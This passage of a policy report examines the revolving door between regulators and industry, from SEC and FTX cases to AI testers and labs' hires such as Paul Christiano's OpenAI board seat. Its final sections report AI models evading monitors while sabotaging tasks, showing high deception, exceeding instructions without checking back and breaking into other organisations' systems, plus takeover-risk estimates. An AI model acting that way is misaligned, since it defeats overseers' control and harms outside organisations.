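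The definition makes it hard to tell what caused the difference. An agency head who came from industry may have been stricter because they knew how firms behave, regardless of what job they wanted next. Some of the comparison group also went to industry. About 64% of agency heads took private-sector jobs afterwards, but only about 48% of those in office in an average year met the definition. If the two figures are roughly comparable, nearly a third of the other heads moved to industry. The study is therefore better evidence about people who spend their careers moving between the two sectors than about the effect of a future job.

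Duchin and Wang also found that agency heads with stricter enforcement records tended to move to firms with higher sales per employee, which they treat as a sign of a better-run firm. The measure is crude, since an oil company will usually have higher sales per employee than a hospital. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that strict enforcement ruins an official's job prospects.

### Can these findings be reconciled?

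Rank explains part of the disagreement. Agency heads can claim credit for a large settlement or a major rule, and future employers can easily find out about both. Junior officials do less visible work, and the company involved may be the only outsider that knows how they handled its case. Patent examiners are a good example. Chicago Booth describes a study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann of more than a million US patent applications, in which examiners who later left for industry were more likely than their colleagues to grant patents. They granted 10% to 16% more patents to the companies that later hired them.

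But rank can't explain the conflicting results for SEC lawyers, who did similar work in both studies. Those results may differ because the researchers measured different things. deHaan and colleagues looked at how tough a lawyer was once a case had begun, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at how much enforcement each lawyer did. Suppose one lawyer brings four strong cases and collects $15 million in each, and another brings six harder ones and collects $10 million in each. Both collect $60 million. The first looks tougher if we compare case outcomes, but more lenient if we count cases. A lawyer who wants to impress law firms might well choose to work like the first. That choice would fit both sets of results, although neither study tested it.

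It also matters whether an employer wants an official's skill or their goodwill at the agency. The one-year limit mostly restricts contact with the old agency, and a former official can still advise a new employer behind the scenes. People who give up pay to avoid the limit are therefore likely to be those who expect to use their contacts, and the high number who later became lobbyists suggests the same. An official who planned to run a company's testing or compliance department would have much less reason to do so. The findings on bunching may therefore apply mainly to officials valued for their goodwill, while specialist defence firms seem to have hired SEC lawyers largely for their skill.

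Other evidence supports this distinction but does not settle it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers to answer the agency's letters amended fewer filings and saw their shares do better afterwards. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for both results, which could reflect either their contacts or their fresher knowledge of the rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits on officials' later jobs should take account of both the agency they left and the role they took.

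A skilled official can still do favours for a future employer. Credit analysts, who rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, aren't government officials but face a similar temptation. Chicago Booth cites research by Elisabeth Kempf, who found that analysts hired by investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues overall, but less accurate about the companies they later joined. She had few such cases, so the second result is tentative. If it is right, someone reviewing an official's whole record could find excellent work and miss the decision that mattered most to the future employer.

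The bureaucratic capital that Duchin and Wang describe offers another explanation, since complicated rules make insiders more valuable. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, describes a broader "market-expansion" incentive, which could also lead officials to bring more cases, seek wider powers for their agency or prefer vague standards to clear rules. Consistent with this, Duchin and Wang found that agencies run by revolving-door regulators were 45% to 60% more likely to issue rules of above-average complexity, and that consulting was the most common job for agency heads after they left.

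The incentive should be strongest for senior officials, because a junior official who makes a rule more complicated shares the benefit with every other expert in the field. The incentive also depends on the employer. Law firms and consultancies earn more when enforcement is strict, because their clients need more help, whereas a company that has to obey the rules usually gains when enforcement is weak. This may be why lawyers who moved to defence law firms had been tough enforcers, while patent examiners had been generous to the companies they joined.

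The agencies with the most bunching had fewer rules, which seems to count against Zheng's theory. But that finding compares very different agencies, whereas Duchin and Wang compared the same agency under different heads, so their evidence on rule-making is more reliable. It still doesn't show that agency heads made rules complex for their own benefit, because heads with industry experience may take on more complicated problems.

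### What would carry over to AI testers

A tester at CAISI or UK AISI who wants to join a lab will likely be seeking a job at the company whose models they test. This makes their position more like a patent examiner's than an SEC lawyer's. Because there are only a few frontier labs, a tester who falls out with one may also lose a large part of the market for their skills, whereas an SEC lawyer who angers one company can still find work at dozens of law firms.

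The financial temptation is probably much larger as well. The New York Times reported that some UK AISI staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Even $2 million a year would be more than 11 times the salary at which the US limit began in 2021. In the example earlier in this section, raising industry pay from 1.5 to 10 times government pay would increase the share of salary an official would sacrifice from about 4.6% to 31%. The packages that make the news probably go to a few sought-after researchers, so a typical tester may have much less to gain. The refusals also show that some testers value the work enough to turn down much higher pay.

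These incentives may affect what testers publish more than what they find. A tester can impress a lab by discovering a serious flaw and reporting it privately, because the lab sees the tester's skill and can fix the problem without embarrassment. The lab would be less pleased if the tester published the flaw or pressed for a delayed release. An ambitious tester could report flaws thoroughly to the lab but omit or play them down in public, and counting the flaws found would not reveal this. An agency could check by comparing each tester's private findings with the published report and recording who decided on each omission.

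Comparing government testers who leave with those who stay may be less informative than it was at the SEC. If most testers plan to stay in government only briefly, those still there may hope for a job at a lab just as much as those who have left did. Both groups could then be equally lenient, and the comparison would show no difference. A more useful comparison would be with tests of the same model by people who can't expect a job at a lab, but few such people have the right skills.

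Small testing bodies may also struggle to keep their best people, even if no tester favours a lab. Pathe reports that the most educated bank regulators left soonest. Performance pay might not solve the problem. Research by Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, described on Kalmenovitz's ProMarket profile page, found that it made regulators work harder but also led the more productive ones to leave for industry. Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, once proposed a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated. A similar ban for AI testers would remove the temptation to favour a future employer, but it might leave a body of about 100 people unable to hire many of the recruits with frontier-model experience that it needs.

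## Does hiring a former regulator make a firm more trusted?

A firm could gain from hiring a former regulator even if nobody's conduct changed, as long as outsiders trusted it more. Jill Sommers, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, joined the board of the trading firm Allston. Markets Media's *Are Ex-Regulators the New Rainmakers?* argued that her appointment should boost confidence in Allston, and might even attract more orders, because a firm with a former regulator on board seemed less likely to get into trouble with regulators. A week earlier, Reuters had reported that the SEC was seeking information on ten large trading firms, including Allston.

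### Why share prices rise

Investors care whether a hire will make the firm more valuable, which can happen without the firm behaving any better. Shive and Forster found that financial firms' shares rose when they hired former regulators, and most studies of other officials found the same. These studies measure abnormal returns, the part of a share-price change that movements in the wider market don't explain.

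*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) studied companies that hired former political appointees from the US Defense Department. *The European Commission and the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2020) did the same for former members of the European Commission. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) looked at newspaper announcements that Japanese companies had hired vice ministers and assistant vice ministers. Unlike the other three papers, *Do Outside Directors with Government Experience Create Value?* (Kang and Zhang, 2018) found that US companies' shares fell.

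| Officials hired | Average abnormal return | Where the result differed |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department appointees, 85 hires (Luechinger and Moser) | +0.79% in one day, +1.05% over two | Tended to be higher for board seats |
| European Commissioners (Luechinger and Moser) | Positive | Larger in the first two years after leaving office |
| Senior Japanese officials, 47 hires (Incerti) | +1.24% in one day, but possibly zero | +2.16% for internal jobs, about zero for directors |
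| Outside directors with US government experience (Kang and Zhang) | −0.56% over three days | Much less negative in regulated industries and at firms that sell a lot to government |

Together, these studies suggest that investors mainly expect former regulators to bring influence or access. Former commissioners' contacts might fade within two years, but they should still know how to run a careful company. Kang and Zhang's negative result largely disappears where a company depends on government. That dependence may also explain why defence companies' shares rose when they gave former officials board seats.

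Luechinger and Moser also studied moves from companies into government, and found that a company's share price rose by about 0.8% when someone connected to it took a senior post at the Defense Department. The company gained no new expertise, so investors presumably expected it to benefit from having a former colleague in office.

Incerti tracked government loans to Japanese companies that hired former officials. By the second and third years after a hire, these loans had grown by roughly 3 billion yen more than those of similar companies, but they returned to their earlier level by the fifth. Only hires from the finance and economy ministries had this effect. Business leaders and officials told Incerti that the recruits were valued more for their connections than for their technical or managerial skill. However, Japanese officials are usually generalists, so the result may not apply to someone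 who has spent years testing AI models.

Canayaz, Martinez and Ozsoylev (2015), in *Is the revolving door of Washington a back door to excess corporate returns?*, found that companies outperformed others by 7.43% a year while US officials who later joined them were still in office. The officials might have helped their future employers, or they might just have joined companies that were already doing well.

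Institutional investors, such as pension funds, also seem to like these appointments. In *The Value of a Politically Connected Board Member*, Hu, Ma and Moe (2025) studied US companies with board members who had moved between government and lobbying. These companies had more institutional investors, who together held a larger share of the stock. The study compares shareholdings and board membership in the same year, so it can't show whether investors responded to the appointment or had already begun to buy.

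Hu and colleagues suggest that investors value the directors' help with lobbying and lawsuits. Companies with such a director spent about 10% less on lobbying over the next three years and faced about 5% fewer new lawsuits the following year. Companies were also more likely to appoint one after a run of lawsuits. Fewer lawsuits could mean better conduct, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a well-connected director might instead persuade a regulator or lawyer to treat the company leniently.

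A higher share price can accompany greater risk. Charles-Cadogan cites research on European bank supervision in which former finance executives on supervisory boards were associated with higher bank valuations, faster growth and lower regulatory capital, the cushion banks hold against losses.

A real safety commitment could lower a firm's share price, even if hiring a former official would otherwise raise it. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion hires a former official, and investors expect the official's contacts to add $1 billion in government contracts. The shares rise by 1%. If the lab also lets the official delay unsafe releases, and investors expect this to cost $2 billion, the expected net loss is $1 billion and the shares fall by 1% instead.

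### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that people dislike the revolving door most when a former official seems to be profiting from a decision or a contact. For *Redefining corruption*, Ellis and Whyte (2016) commissioned YouGov to put several scenarios to 1,745 British adults. In one, the head of the tax authority cuts a company's bill from £250 million to £50 million, then becomes an adviser to the accountancy firm that helped the company negotiate. YouGov told respondents that current rules allowed this and asked, "Do you think appointments like this should be prohibited?" Of the respondents, 75% said yes, 9% said no and the rest didn't know.

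In another scenario, a health minister helps award a contract to a private healthcare company and joins its board less than a year later, for £100,000 a year plus £250,000 in shares. Seventy-three percent of respondents wanted to prohibit "profiting from political experience in this way". That wording invites disapproval. Both scenarios also include a decision that looks like a favour, and neither mentions any benefit from the official's expertise. The results are therefore a poor guide to what people would think of a government tester who joins a lab's safety team.

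Whether people object to former ministers working in industry appears to depend on the job. YouGov polled Britons in 2021, after a row over former prime minister David Cameron's lobbying for the finance company Greensill. It found that 61% thought it unacceptable for former ministers to help companies win government contracts, while 15% thought it acceptable. But 45% thought it acceptable for former ministers to take seats on company boards, and 22% thought it unacceptable.

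Americans also favour longer waits before former officials can lobby. *Americans on Lobbying Restrictions*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 2,606 registered voters in June 2022. After receiving a short briefing and arguments on both sides, 71% supported making senior executive-branch officials wait five years, instead of one or two, before lobbying their old agency. Support was 72% among both Republicans and Democrats.

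None of these surveys asked whether a hire would make people trust the company more. Someone might want to ban such moves and still assume they make the company more competent. Campbell and Cowley, who ran experiments on British politicians' second jobs, warn that most people probably haven't thought deeply about the issue and might answer differently if they knew more about the work. The public evidence on trust in the hiring firm is therefore thin, especially for technical staff at AI labs.

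A survey experiment could test whether hiring a former regulator makes a firm more trusted. Researchers could randomly show each person one of three announcements, in which a firm hires an experienced engineer, a former government tester, or a former government tester with the power to stop a release. If the last two raised trust equally, people would be responding to the tester's past and ignoring the power that makes the appointment informative about the firm's safety commitments.

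Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most US voters don't trust AI companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests, so labs have a reason to seek credibility from outside. But hiring a former official may not add much. AP-NORC (2026) found that only 44% of US adults had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the figure rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats, so the same official might reassure different people in different years.

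### What FTX's hires told its customers

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, hired former regulators and then failed. In November 2021, its US affiliate announced that Mark Wetjen would lead its policy and regulatory strategy. Wetjen had been a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from 2011 to 2015 and its acting chairman for part of 2014. CoinDesk (2021) reported that he would handle communications with regulators and Congress and advise on compliance. Jill Sommers, who had served on the commission for six years, later joined the board of FTX's US derivatives subsidiary.

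FTX presented the appointments as part of an effort to become a regulated business. Blockworks' *FTX US Hires Former CFTC Commissioner to Lead Policy and Regulatory Strategy* reports that the president of FTX US expected Wetjen to help it become the first US-regulated crypto exchange to offer derivatives to its users. Post's *FTX US Derivatives adds former CFTC commissioner to board* quotes Sommers praising the company's transparency and its progress towards becoming "the most regulated digital asset exchange in the world".

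FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, a year after it announced Wetjen's appointment. It had let Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, use billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Wetjen or Sommers.

The hires did show that FTX wanted the CFTC to oversee crypto and needed the agency's permission to expand. In May 2022, it asked to let ordinary traders trade crypto with borrowed money and bypass the usual brokers. After the collapse, three former CFTC officials said in Risk.net's *FTX US clearing proposals 'dead in the water'* that the request had no chance. A dishonest exchange had as much to gain from approval as an honest one, and either would have found a former commissioner useful.

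Sommers had joined the board of FTX's regulated US derivatives business, also known as LedgerX, which was one of the few solvent parts of the group, according to Gizmodo. Customers of the main exchange made a mistake if they took comfort from her appointment, because she had no role in looking after their deposits. A lab's customers could make a similar mistake if a former tester worked on the safeguards for its chatbot but had no say over the models the lab used internally.

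It is harder to show that the hires misled anyone. In a speech on the CFTC's website, one of its officials said that FTX built its messaging around being trusted and safe, and gained the public's trust before violating it. The official also blamed gatekeepers and raised questions about the checks venture capital investors had made. But FTX had many ways to win trust, and nobody appears to have measured how many customers knew about Wetjen or Sommers, let alone deposited money because of them. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the hires gave customers no useful warning.

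Former regulators at FTX also helped connect Bankman-Fried with senior officials at the CFTC, according to emails that the Los Angeles Times (2022) described. One of them was FTX's general counsel, Ryne Miller, who had been legal counsel to Gary Gensler when Gensler chaired the CFTC. International Business Times' *Leaked Emails Reveal Shocking Connection Between SBF, CFTC Commissioner Wetjen And FDIC* recounts that Bankman-Fried also used Wetjen to approach the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) about six months before the collapse.

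Access did not guarantee favourable treatment. In August 2022, the FDIC's lawyers wrote to FTX US that they had reason to believe it had made false and misleading statements about deposit insurance. Their letter, *Potential Violations of Section 18(a)(4) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2022), was better evidence for customers than either appointment because it concerned what the firm had told them about the safety of their money.

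One failure can't show whether hiring a former regulator predicts collapse, since other crypto businesses and their investors made similar hires. GARP reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took on Brian Quintenz, another former CFTC commissioner, and William Hinman, a former SEC director. Researchers would need to compare failure rates across all comparable firms, with and without such hires. If, for example, 2 of 20 crypto firms with a former regulator collapsed, and 8 of 80 without one did, the rate would be 10% in both groups, and the hire would not help predict failure.

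### When does a personal reputation restrain a firm?

Defenders of these appointments can reply that former regulators risk their own reputations and can resign publicly if the firm misbehaves. A firm that fears such a resignation may behave better.

The strength of the threat depends on several things, which a simple inequality can bring together. It should deter misconduct when

d × s × L > G

The risk that a former regulator will resign gives the firm reason to avoid misconduct when d × s × L is greater than G. Here d is the chance that the former regulator discovers the misconduct, s is the chance that they then resign and explain why, L is what the firm would lose as a result, and G is what it gains from the misconduct. Suppose G is $50 million, s is 0.5 and L is $400 million. If d is 60%, the expected loss is $120 million, and the firm has reason to avoid the misconduct. If d is only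 10%, the expected loss is $20 million, which is too small to deter it.

Whether a former regulator would discover a problem at the firm depends mostly on the job. Someone who handles relations with Congress has little reason to see a firm's bank records or a lab's raw test results. A board seat offers more access in principle, but Kang and Zhang found that directors with government experience were more likely than other outside directors to have poor attendance at board meetings, especially if they sat on several boards or had social ties to the chief executive. Attendance was less of a problem in regulated industries.

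A former regulator who resigns must also be willing to say why. Resigning can mean giving up unvested shares, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from explaining the decision. Future employers may also avoid someone who has publicly accused their last employer. A former regulator can keep a clear conscience by resigning quietly "for personal reasons", but customers learn very little from it.

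A firm loses most from an accusation when it depends on trust and outsiders can understand the accusation. Even then, the threat of an accusation may add little if the firm is already hiding something that would destroy it. By the time Wetjen joined FTX, for example, anyone who exposed what it was doing with customers' money would have ruined it. One more person who might find out could deter such a firm only by making discovery more likely.

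A former regulator may also be risking less of their reputation than it seems. After FTX, Wetjen became global head of policy and regulatory affairs at OKX, another crypto exchange, and in 2026 he joined the trading platform Backpack as president of its US business, according to FIA (2026). His later employers may reasonably have concluded that he had no part in the fraud. But if employers forgive people who didn't know what was going on, a former regulator has less to lose from a scandal and less reason to ask awkward questions. The risk to their reputation would be greater if they had a stated duty to check particular facts, because not knowing those facts would then also be a failure.

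### Borrowed and earned credibility

A firm borrows credibility when people trust it because of what a recruit did in a previous job. This can happen as soon as the firm announces the hire. The American Prospect, a magazine critical of the crypto industry, argues that the Blockchain Association, a trade body, hired the CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger partly for the credibility of her former office. The association hired her after FTX had collapsed, so the industry evidently still thought that such a background would add credibility.

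A firm earns credibility by making sacrifices, such as publishing an unflattering test result or delaying a profitable product. This takes longer than hiring a former regulator, but the credibility doesn't depend on whether the audience admires the recruit's old agency.

When a firm's hiring and its conduct point to different conclusions, conduct should usually count for more. In the earlier invented example, an ordinary policy hire raised the chance that a firm was committed from 40% to 44%. If a regulator then accuses the firm of misleading customers, and uncommitted firms are four times as likely as committed ones to face such an accusation, the chance falls to about 17%. A second ordinary policy hire would raise it only to about 19%, even if it counted as fully independent evidence.

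## Whom have the AI labs hired, and what did the labs do next?

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists senior Biden administration officials who have since gone to work in AI. The project is an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. It had found 98 people by 3 August and more than 100 by 12 August, when it published *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9.

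The group searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. It judged seniority by job title and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. It also counted chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies and venture capital firms as AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together account for fewer than half of the people on the list.

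The list can't show whether AI labs hire more officials than other companies do, or whether they prefer one party. It leaves out anyone who served only under Trump or in a state government, and its counts aren't adjusted for company size. The counts also depend on how many officials needed work. Political appointees usually lose their jobs when the presidency changes hands, and the group accepts that cuts to the civil service may have pushed out others who had planned to stay. Labs that were growing quickly in 2025 could therefore hire from an unusually large pool of experienced officials.

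The Revolving Door Project worries most that these people might return to government. It wants to keep them out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, especially in AI policy and procurement. In this account, a lab gains because some former officials will hold office again, whereas in the quid pro quo hypothesis officials do the firm a favour before it hires them.

Few of the recruits seem to have overseen AI. None of the 11 the group names at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from CAISI. Two of OpenAI's recruits worked in the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but in the office that subsidised chip factories. All nine at Meta came from the State Department or the White House. The clearest exception is Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the US AI Safety Institute, who joined Anthropic in 2025. But even she did not go into model testing, as she runs the company's Beneficial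 Deployments team, which promotes uses of its models in fields such as education and health.

The group's August summary gave no separate figures for Google DeepMind or for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nobody seems to be publicly known to have moved from the EU AI Office to a frontier lab, but that may only be because the office's powers are so new.

### What the recruits do

Several of the best-known recruits work on policy. Dean Ball was a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In July 2026, he joined OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between labs, governments and society. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) links the hire, made when 42 state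 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, to the company's plans to go public. It adds that Ball often criticises AI firms and would keep a post at a think tank. He may well improve OpenAI's thinking, but his published job description does not give him a say over what the company releases.

Ann O'Leary became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026. She was once chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and had since spent more than four years at a law firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). In Emery and Faccio's study of federal contracts, firms gained nothing measurable from hiring people who had left an agency long before. O'Leary's contacts may have stayed more useful, because Newsom was still governor and California had just passed the main US law on frontier AI.

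Anthropic made a similar appointment in August, when Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar became its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and had led the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, reports that he would manage relations with the US government while the company was fighting a Pentagon blacklist and was in disputes over export controls. Any lab in that position would want an experienced negotiator, whether or not it was careful with its models.

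Other recruits help labs work with government as a customer. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Defense Department official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, and Sasha Baker, who served at the Defense Department and the National Security Council, works on its national security policy. At Anthropic, Joel Meyer runs sales and other work with federal civilian agencies. He held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up its first AI task force. These jobs are similar to the ones Emery and Faccio studied, so their findings on contracts are a better guide here than the research on compliance.

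Board members have more authority than most employees. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. According to OpenAI (2024), he also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board on major safety decisions. A likely reason for his appointment is his knowledge of how foreign intelligence services steal secrets. OpenAI can hardly have appointed him to influence the NSA's role in AI testing, which the agency took on only two years later.

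Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. The company had clashed publicly with Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, a few months earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). The Information reported that Anthropic had also annoyed Trump officials in 2025 by hiring several former Biden staff, and had then called off plans to give its top government relations job to a Republican. Liddell's appointment looks partly like an attempt to repair the relationship, although he also brought experience as a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic has also sought political experience in Britain, where its recruits include Rishi Sunak, Matt Clifford and Liam Booth-Smith.

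### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's nonprofit board

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a government specialist in testing AI models, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI's releases. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

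From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He also helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute, where he worked on testing frontier models, including for abilities that could threaten national security.

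Some reports got his position wrong. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) states that he had left CAISI, but also describes him as a senior adviser to a government safety office. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* puts his CAISI work in the past tense and describes him as a full member of both boards. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement states that he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI when he joined. He was therefore a serving official, not a former one, and also had a duty to oversee a company that CAISI tests.

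The announcement deals with this conflict in a footnote. Christiano will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal matters because it also covers OpenAI's rivals. Without it, he could have examined an unreleased model from Anthropic or Google while advising OpenAI on its own release.

But the recusal makes CAISI's work harder, because model testing is its main work and it has few people with his experience. It is also debatable whether some work, such as helping CAISI write a security standard for every lab, would count as related to OpenAI and fall under the recusal. He would also still know what he learned from earlier tests of other companies' models. The Foundation did not explain who would enforce the arrangement, when it first approached him, or whether it would pay him.

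### What the committee can do

The committee's powers come largely from a deal with two states. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object when it restructured in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require extra safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and see the same safety information as the directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the directors must consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests.

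The restructuring also required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who served on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, noted in September that only Kolter did. OpenAI appointed Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline. An appointment that a company has to make is weak evidence of its intentions, but OpenAI could have chosen somebody much less worried about AI than Christiano.

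Christiano explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, and that each improvement would then speed up the next. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power or hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these numbers expressed his beliefs only roughly. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

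He also wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that people should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI would have preferred a warmer statement if it had wanted only to borrow his reputation.

### The arguments over his appointment

The best argument for appointing Christiano is that it combines relevant expertise with formal power. Of the committee members listed in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Kolter was the only academic specialist in machine learning. The others were a technology executive, a former general counsel of Sony, and Nakasone. Christiano knows how testers find dangerous abilities and how a model might conceal them, so he should be harder to reassure with selective results. Unlike a policy recruit, he also sits on a body that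 can make his appointment a burden for an uncommitted lab, as a costly signal requires.

He has also kept criticising the industry in public. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November podcast in which Christiano raised his estimate of that risk to around 10%. He called on labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take months. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He was speaking for himself, not the board, but a director who publicly asks his own company to stop part of its core research is at least not there to provide good publicity.

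Critics see this as a contradiction. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, asks why someone with these fears would help to run an AI lab. Wilkins slightly overstates the fears by presenting even odds as perhaps the best available, when Christiano gave those odds for a world that builds AI as fast as it can. The objection still deserves an answer, and Christiano's is that OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it behaved well. Whether he is right depends on how much the committee can change. If it can stop the company, a pessimist has more reason than most people to join, but otherwise his presence may reassure the public about risks he can't reduce.

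The committee may be weak. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The campaign Not For Private Gain objects that the committee consists of part-time board members. It found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, so they may have to rely on the company's own staff for test results.

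Financial News also describes a concern that AI companies are hiring officials and academics to influence regulation. Christiano's recusal makes direct influence on OpenAI's tests unlikely. The concern about lost talent is harder to dismiss, because the government can lose much of an expert's usefulness even when the expert keeps the job.

His past connections also make his case harder to interpret. According to Financial News, he once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and belonged to the trust that helps oversee Anthropic until he joined the government in 2024. METR, which evaluates AI models for several labs, began as part of the research centre he founded. Frontier AI is a small field, so a lab that insisted on a director without such ties might struggle to find one who understood the tests.

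### What OpenAI released and what it held back

Appointments and safety decisions came close together at OpenAI in 2026.

| 2026 | Appointments | OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| January | Ann O'Leary (policy) | Backs a joint California proposal on children and chatbots |
| May | | Publishes a narrower safety framework |
| July | Dean Ball (policy) | Discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
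| August | | Slows work on its Astra model and asks California to strengthen its AI law |
| 3 September | | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano (nonprofit board) | |
| 28 September | | Confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | | Publishes its safety report on GPT-6.2 |

The Safety and Security Committee had used its powers before Christiano arrived. Kolter told the court in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up others. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said the company hadn't resisted. This testimony is the best reply to Weissman, but it is hard to weigh without the dates, the reasons or the length of the delays. A company might accept a short delay because it loses little by it.

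OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra before Christiano joined. In early August, it told reporters that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

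OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September, along with some unflattering results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within the limits people set, but harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's monitors while sabotaging a task, it sometimes succeeded. Publishing these results gave critics material they could not easily have found themselves. It also confirmed that OpenAI was willing to release a model whose reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

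Less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), which quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Cancelling a product weeks before its planned launch is costly, so this is better evidence of commitment than any of the appointments. It is unclear what part the committee played, if any. The Wall Street Journal also broke the news first, so outsiders can't assume that OpenAI would have announced the decision unprompted.

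OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 50 days after the company cancelled GPT-6.1, and it includes a section on a form of deception. The short gap could mean that OpenAI fixed the fault quickly, or that it had a successor nearly ready and lost little by dropping GPT-6.1. To tell which, an outsider would need to see results from the same deception tests on both models and the pass mark OpenAI applied to each.

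Anthropic withheld Mythos over its hacking abilities four months before Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first lab to publicly slow a model over such concerns. The cases differ slightly because Anthropic limited access to a finished model, while OpenAI also paused development. Neither lab has a clean record on containment. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. Not For Private Gain, which considers OpenAI's the most serious, describes how models from both companies got into other organisations' systems.

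### Safety frameworks and safety staff

OpenAI's main safety promises are in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026, it added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, and in some cases requires it to stop development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. The newer framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases and has no requirement to stop development.

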